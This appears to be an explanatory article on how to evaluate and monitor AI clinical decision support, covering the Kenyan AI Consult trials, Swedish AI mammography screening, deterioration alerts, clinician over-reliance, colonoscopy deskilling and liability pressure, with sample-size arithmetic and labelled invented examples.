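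*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave the newer version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

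| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Errors avoided per 1,000 visits | Implied errors per 1,000 visits without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 88 | about 280 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 36 | about 360 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 55 | about 350 |
| Treatment | 13% | 72 | about 550 |

By the raters' standards, more than half of the patients seen without AI received treatment that was wrong in some way. But when Penda's staff phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of the group seen without AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant.

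Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even after a clinician makes a mistake, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers in the later trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many of the conditions go away by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes very little.

The number of patients who recover because of the software can be much smaller than the number of diagnostic errors it avoids. In an invented example, the better diagnosis changes the treatment in half of the 55 cases per 1,000 visits where an error is avoided. Four in five of those patients take the treatment, and one in ten of those who take it would have stayed ill without it. About two patients per 1,000 visits then recover because of the software.

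The errors are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the physicians rated the officers' written notes. An officer who asked about a cough but didn't record the answer could be marked as making a history-taking error. AI Consult prompts people to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the consultation. History-taking improved most, which fits this explanation. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped pay for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

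OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that officers using the software left the problems that triggered red alerts uncorrected in 35% to 40% of visits during the first month, about the same share as in the group that saw no alerts. Penda then sent colleagues to explain the tool, coached individual officers and praised those who used it well. The share fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed near 40% in the group without alerts. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching might benefit much less.

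### Why researchers randomize clinicians

The simplest trial would randomly switch the AI on or off for each patient, but clinicians learn from the advice. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. An officer whom the software has reminded ten times to record a child's temperature will probably record the next child's without a reminder. If that child is in the comparison group, the trial underestimates the AI's benefit.

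Researchers therefore often assign whole clinicians to one group or the other. This makes the comparison cleaner but less precise, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A careful officer's 90 patients tell us less about the AI than 90 patients of 90 different officers would. The loss of precision is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

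The correlation measures how similar results are among patients of the same clinician, from 0 if they are no more alike than those of other clinicians' patients to 1 if they are identical. In the randomized Kenyan trial, the researchers planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.0056. With that many patients per officer, even this small correlation means the trial needs 50% more patients than it would if the correlation were 0.

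Officers at the same clinic also talk to each other, which could be a reason to randomize clinics. But with 16 clinics of about 584 patients each, the same correlation would give a design effect of 4.3, so some 9,300 patients would provide only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. Randomizing whole clinics or wards makes sense mainly when the tool acts on a team, such as an alert sent to everyone on a ward.

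### The Kenyan randomized trial

The randomized trial, also at Penda's clinics, began on 22 April 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The University of Birmingham describes the trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

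The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing their group, and physicians then judged each reported problem. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event. Safety events included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths, so even this outcome is partly a process measure.

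An adjusted odds ratio below 1 means that the event was less common with AI, after allowing for differences between clinics and between officers.

| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
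| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Better rating for completeness of notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the three ratings they gave clearly favour the AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. Measures that depend less on wording did not improve. Besides antibiotic use, the researchers checked malaria drugs, high blood pressure and malnutrition in children, and found no clear differences. These comparisons involved few patients, so the researchers could have missed some improvement.

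Officers also didn't follow all of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Much of the possible benefit was therefore probably lost before anyone filled a prescription.

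The timing may also have hidden some benefit. The trial started five days after the earlier study ended, at the same chain of clinics. Some officers in the group without AI had probably spent the previous months using AI Consult and may have kept the habits they learned from it.

One cost result did favour the software. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), while the model cost about four cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning the software would include more than the model's fees.

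### More failures in total, but fewer at each clinic

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 points to fewer failures with AI. Both can be true if a larger share of the AI group's patients were at clinics where failures were common with or without AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
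|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because two-thirds of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. The real groups were unbalanced in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without.

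The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics, and most clinics had very few of the roughly 200 failures.

### How many patients would be enough

With two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

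n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome without and with AI. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and it gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The formula gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² × 1.5 = about 3,470

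per group, or 6,900 in all. The researchers also allowed for losing 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000.

Halving the failure rate was ambitious for a tool that comments on notes. The next table keeps the same design effect but assumes smaller effects or a rarer outcome.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
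| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.8% | 219,000 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.4% | 0.2% | 35,000 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues write that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death would take more than 100,000 patients. The last row of the table shows a similar number, about 109,000, even if the patients' results were completely independent. The trial would have to be this large because the difference between the groups is only one patient in 1,000, and chance alone easily moves a rate by that much in a smaller trial.

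NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a more exact figure from Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, who says that about 139,000 people would be needed. NPR mentions this figure in connection with treatment failure, but it fits hospitalization and death better. Detecting a 23% fall from the trial's actual rate of 0.37% for those outcomes would take about 144,000 independent patients. Detecting a 23% fall in treatment failure would take only about 40,000, even after allowing for the design effect.

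But other benefits are worth knowing about too. In the invented example above, the software helped two patients per 1,000, which would lower treatment failure from 2% to 1.8%. Detecting that reduction would take more than 200,000 patients, so the AI Consult trial, with 9,347, had no realistic chance. Even if AI Consult really lowers treatment failure by a quarter, the trial had only about one chance in three of detecting it.

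### No proof of benefit, and none of equivalence

The confidence interval for treatment failure runs from 45% lower odds with AI to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Both intervals include no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI reduced treatment failures.

The result also doesn't establish that care with and without AI is equally good. To claim equivalence, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, and the whole interval must fit inside that margin. If a clinic would ignore a difference of up to five failures per 1,000 in either direction, an interval that extends to 13 fewer doesn't fit, so a benefit the clinic would care about is still possible. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that large effects are unlikely. This is reasonable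 if "large" means the halving they had planned to detect, although the interval only narrowly excludes a halving.

The trial is fairly reassuring about common harms, since even the unfavourable end of the interval is only one extra failure per 1,000. More patients dropped out of contact in the AI group (61, against 29 without AI), which matters a little because each group had only about 100 failures. For hospitalization and death, the interval runs from 70% lower odds to nearly double the odds. The paper's abstract describes the software as safe, but its discussion gives better guidance by warning against reading the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

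The trial's fourteen-day follow-up could also miss some benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the boy would have gone home without the alert. He might well have recovered from his cold within two weeks, and the trial would have recorded a success. A few cases like this could justify a cost of four cents per patient, but we can't judge from one story how common they are or how often an alert leads to a pointless referral.

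### Breast screening in Sweden

Screening trials can get closer to patient outcomes by counting interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. These include tumours that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and did not raise more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

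The drop in interval cancers is better evidence about women's health than the rise in sensitivity, though the rise looks like the stronger result. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers found at or between screenings that were found at screening; those found between screenings are the interval cancers. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, about 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. With 12% fewer interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, a group with the same number of women screened with AI would have about 95 found at screening and 23 between screenings.

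| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Found between screenings | 26 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 118 |

Radiologists with AI found about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about three fewer appeared afterwards. Randomization should have given both groups roughly the same number of women with cancer, so the other 18 must mostly be cancers that a later screening would have found, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. Earlier treatment may help women with the first kind, but women with the second kind get surgery they didn't need.

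The next round of screening will help distinguish these possibilities. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time. It will take much longer to learn whether fewer women die of breast cancer, because such deaths are rare and often come many years after diagnosis.

Sweden may not need to wait for that to use the AI. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. A tool that saves that much work is worth having if women do no worse, which is easier to show than an improvement. The Kenyan software saved no time (the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups), so the case for it depends much more on whether patients benefit.

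### Alerts that call a rapid response team

Outcomes are easier to measure among patients who are very ill. In 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The index computes a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the software notifies the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who come to the bedside. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports the results for 23,132 high-risk patients.

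| | Before the alerts | After the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Hospital stays with a call to the rapid response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The adjusted odds of death were 18% lower after the alerts began, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Death is the most important outcome, and measuring it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. The alerts go straight to people whose job is to act on them, which avoids several of the steps at which the Kenyan advice could fail.

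The study's weakness is that it compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have lowered the death rate. The hospitals trained their staff while they introduced the alerts, and Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that they were also in the last stages of moving to a new records system at the time. RWJBarnabas Health itself attributes the benefit to the whole programme. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior researcher, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

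A new records system could also change who counts as high-risk. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. If nurses then start entering vital signs more often, the score may flag another 242 patients with brief, harmless abnormalities, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (231 of 1,242) with the same number of deaths. Adjusting for risk should remove some of this effect, and the improvement was smaller after adjustment than the 24% fall in the unadjusted odds of death.

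The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Deaths fell by 4.5 percentage points, while calls to the rapid response team rose by 12.2 percentage points. If the additional calls explained the whole fall, more than one in three of them would have saved a life. Earlier calls for patients who would have got one anyway may have helped too, but something besides the alerts probably contributed. The score also ranked among the worst of the six early warning scores that Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared at seven hospitals.

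Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports only an association, which is all the study's design can establish. RWJBarnabas Health makes the stronger claim that the software helped to reduce deaths.

A trial summarized in NEJM Journal Watch provides better evidence that alerts of this kind can save lives. It randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a different warning system, which applies machine learning to what nurses record. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. A 42% reduction is surprisingly large, and a later trial may well find a smaller one. But because the units were randomized, a new records system or a general fall in deaths can't easily explain the difference.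 The trial also shows that researchers can study an outcome that affects fewer than 1% of patients if they have enough patients and the effect is big.

A hospital that can't randomize can sometimes estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients just below and just above the score that triggers it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, from 2024, did this with the Epic index in four units of one hospital. If the alert goes off at a score of 60, patients who peak at 59 don't trigger it, though they are almost as ill as patients who reach 60. A sudden difference in results at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest. The study's main outcome was escalation of care, which included calls to the rapid response team and transfers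 to intensive care. More escalation could be a good sign or a bad one, because an alert is meant to bring help sooner.

A randomized trial of the New Jersey alerts would have needed about 2,500 independent patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6%. Randomizing by hospital would have raised that number considerably, but the study had more than 23,000 patients. The hospitals tried the alerts at one site first and then extended them to the other ten. They could have chosen the order at random and left a few months between starts. Every hospital would still have received the alerts, and those still waiting would have served as the comparison for those that had started.

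## Monitoring the tool and its users after adoption

A trial tests one version of the software with one group of clinicians and one set of patients, and all of these can change afterwards. A clinic may buy a new camera, which changes the images, or start receiving patients from a screening programme, which changes the share of patients with cancer. The vendor may replace the model. Clinicians may come to trust the tool too much, stop using it, or get worse at working without it.

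An update needs a new test even if the vendor reports the same accuracy as before. If the old version mostly failed on odd-looking lesions and the new one fails on ordinary-looking ones, clinicians will probably catch fewer of its mistakes. A hospital can keep a few hundred cases with known diagnoses and run every new version on them before clinicians see it. The hospital should check which answers changed as well as the total score.

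### Physicians who did not learn from their patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice a faulty tool when patients don't respond as it predicted, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

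The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
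| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. The average physician saw about 19 "low sensitivity" patients who didn't take it, and about 13 of them recovered. Physicians still gave the drug a rating of 47 for that group. For "highly sensitive" patients, the ratings were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the share of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often the patients who took it recovered, without considering how many would have recovered without it.

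The physicians' decisions also made the AI look right. In the first experiment, about 65% of the patients classed as "highly sensitive" recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because physicians gave fewer of the others an effective drug. A hospital that checked the AI by comparing recovery rates between its two classes would have wrongly concluded that a worthless classification worked. A valid check compares patients who received the same treatment.

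Even a physician who made that comparison had little data. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the difference between their recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. But chance errors should have gone in both directions, and the physicians' ratings differed on average by about 20 points in the direction of the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the patients.

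Real doctors know more about their patients, but they seldom see 60 similar cases in a row or learn each result immediately. A hospital therefore can't count on them to notice a faulty tool. It has to pool results from many clinicians, which can reveal a pattern that no single clinician could see.

### When clinicians stop opening the tool

A tool can also lose its effect when clinicians use it less, even if its outputs remain good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30%. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both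 units.

Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician opened the software by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If a physician opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the same trend would bring this down to about 10% eight hours later:

0.6 / 0.4 × 0.72⁸ = 0.108, and 0.108 / 1.108 = 9.8%

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. This is plausible, but it could also be because the department gets busier during a shift, or because late in the day a doctor mostly has patients whose plan is already settled. The separate fall over four weeks might be due to the novelty wearing off.

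When physicians use the advice less, its benefit doesn't necessarily fall in proportion. Physicians had about three times the odds of opening SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they may have kept using it where it helped most. A count of openings also can't show whether tired physicians check the advice less carefully when they do open it.

Users can also keep using a tool while reporting fewer problems with it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital first tested with 28 physicians and then offered to everyone. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and write notes. They sent less feedback than the physicians in the pilot. A fall in reported problems is therefore weak evidence that a tool has improved, and Yuksel recommends adding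 automated monitoring.

### Does AI make doctors worse without it?

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether experienced doctors who have become used to AI find fewer adenomas when they work without it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer, and doctors look for them during a colonoscopy.

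In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a randomized trial, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software's introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma or cancer. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) gives the rate for days with AI.

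| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If this continued, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would have an undetected adenoma. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors probably missed mostly smaller growths.

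Workload is a serious rival explanation. The same 19 doctors did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, not counting the first 100 at each centre. A hurried doctor may withdraw the instrument faster and see less, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal times. The last row of the table also fits this explanation. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, and AI helped at all, they should have done at least as well with it on as they did in the earlier period. Instead, their detection rate was three percentage points lower, although this difference could be due to chance.

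The patients had changed too. Those in the later group were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained.

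In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". That may be right, but a heavier workload could also have affected most of the doctors at once.

A later trial in Norway did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

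| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely on this measure.

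Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

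The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. About 17 months also passed between their first and last phases, and normal learning during that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

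Neither later study tests whether workload or case mix caused the Polish result. A lasting loss of skill is therefore unproven. A temporary loss during regular use remains possible, and would matter whenever the software fails or is unavailable.

Deskilling would also distort trials. A Polish centre that compared only its AI days with its other days would have credited the software with a gain of 2.9 percentage points, although detection on both kinds of day was lower than before the software arrived. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling in the comparison groups may account for some of that difference. Testing this would require checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had been using it on other patients.

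### Legal pressure to agree with the AI

Doctors may also follow wrong advice because disagreeing with it seems legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a 2025 *NEJM AI* mock-jury study led by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with the sham AI. Mock jurors judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed that caused permanent damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case.

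Many jurors would side with a badly harmed patient whatever the AI had found, so these percentages do not measure the AI's effect. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), a Brown University magazine, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality that the radiologist missed or missed it too, and jurors either were or were not told its error rate. Jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI had found the abnormality than when it had missed it.

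A radiologist who knows this has a reason, unrelated to the scan, to agree with the AI. Suppose she normally orders another test when the risk of cancer is at least 5%, which means she treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless test. If the AI's flag makes a miss twice as bad for her, the ratio becomes 38 and her threshold falls to 1/39, or about 2.6%. She would now order the test for a patient whose risk she puts at 4% after counting the AI's flag as evidence.

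The legal pressure mainly makes radiologists less likely to reject false alarms. If the AI wrongly calls a scan normal, the radiologist can disagree by ordering a test, and patients rarely have grounds to sue over that. But radiologists may also feel safer than they should when they agree with a wrong all-clear, because jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein is concerned about defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves by ordering scans that cost money and worry patients.

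The research measured jurors' opinions, so we don't know how much radiologists change their decisions. A real trial also has opposing experts, and there are few legal precedents. Still, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong, which gives a hospital another reason to measure its own tool's false-alarm rate. In a follow-up study, reading the scan twice also seemed to lower the legal risk, though AJMC (2026) cautions that this may not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

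In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product used as intended harms a patient. The association wants hospitals and other organizations to be responsible if they require doctors to use a product that causes a harmful error (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Currently, a contract can leave that responsibility with the doctor. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

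Such protection could make it easier for doctors to reject a false alarm, but also to accept advice without checking it. Its effect on resistance would depend on whether doctors who override the AI for good reasons get the same protection as those who follow it.

### What regulators say about over-reliance

The FDA guidance on decision support software treats over-reliance mainly as a design question. Its condition that clinicians should not have to rely primarily on a recommendation concerns what makers intend, so a program can meet it when it is sold even if users stop reviewing the recommendations a year later.

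Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, as the forewarned students in the prescribing experiment and the trained physicians in Qazi's trial showed. Giving clinicians the power to overrule the AI also achieves little if they don't recognize when to use it, as happened with the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues.

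The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Vendors are well placed to detect a fault in the software, but they usually can't see what the clinician thought before reading the advice, so the hospital has to collect that information itself.

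### What to record

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which the clinician's decision differs from the AI's advice. It is easy to misread because it does not distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians override it 100 times. All 1,000 decisions are right if every override corrects a mistake, but only 800 are right if every override rejects good advice. A falling override rate could likewise mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

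To tell these apart, the hospital needs to record the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and version, and the final decision, then establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of cases. Auditing cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's is the most efficient way to measure the reliance rates and find most harmful reversals. The audit should also include a smaller random sample of cases where the two agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

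| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of cases in which clinicians open the advice | Lost interest, a heavier workload or an awkward screen |
| AI's error rate, by version and type of patient | A faulty update or a different mix of patients |
| Override rate | Better software, less checking or less trust |
| Harmful reversals in audited cases | More wrong advice or less resistance to it |
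| Accuracy without AI | Loss of skill, a heavier workload or harder cases |

Harmful reversals are uncommon, so a small audit will miss all but very large changes in their rate. Physicians using CORA made 23 in 736 decisions, or about 3%. A hospital would need about 750 randomly chosen decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. If it audits only disagreements, it has to scale the results up to all decisions before comparing periods. The hospital can get earlier warning by testing clinicians briefly every few months on stored cases, with some deliberately wrong advice. The test puts no patients at risk, although clinicians may be more careful when they know it is a test.

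The hospital can measure accuracy without AI on the same stored cases or on days when the software is off. For colonoscopy, detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations before adoption and 820 after. A doctor who does 300 a year would need almost three years to complete each set, so the hospital should usually judge the department as a whole. It should also record workload and the reason for each examination, because changes in either could explain a fall, as in the Polish study.

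A log of disagreements could also interest a plaintiff's lawyer. Clinicians who fear this may change their first answers to match what they expect from the AI, which would ruin the data. The hospital should therefore take legal advice and tell clinicians which people can see the log before data collection starts.

Most of these records can begin on the day the tool arrives, but measurements of how well clinicians work without it have to begin earlier. Once they have used the AI for a few months, switching it off for a day shows their current unaided skill, which may have changed since the tool arrived.
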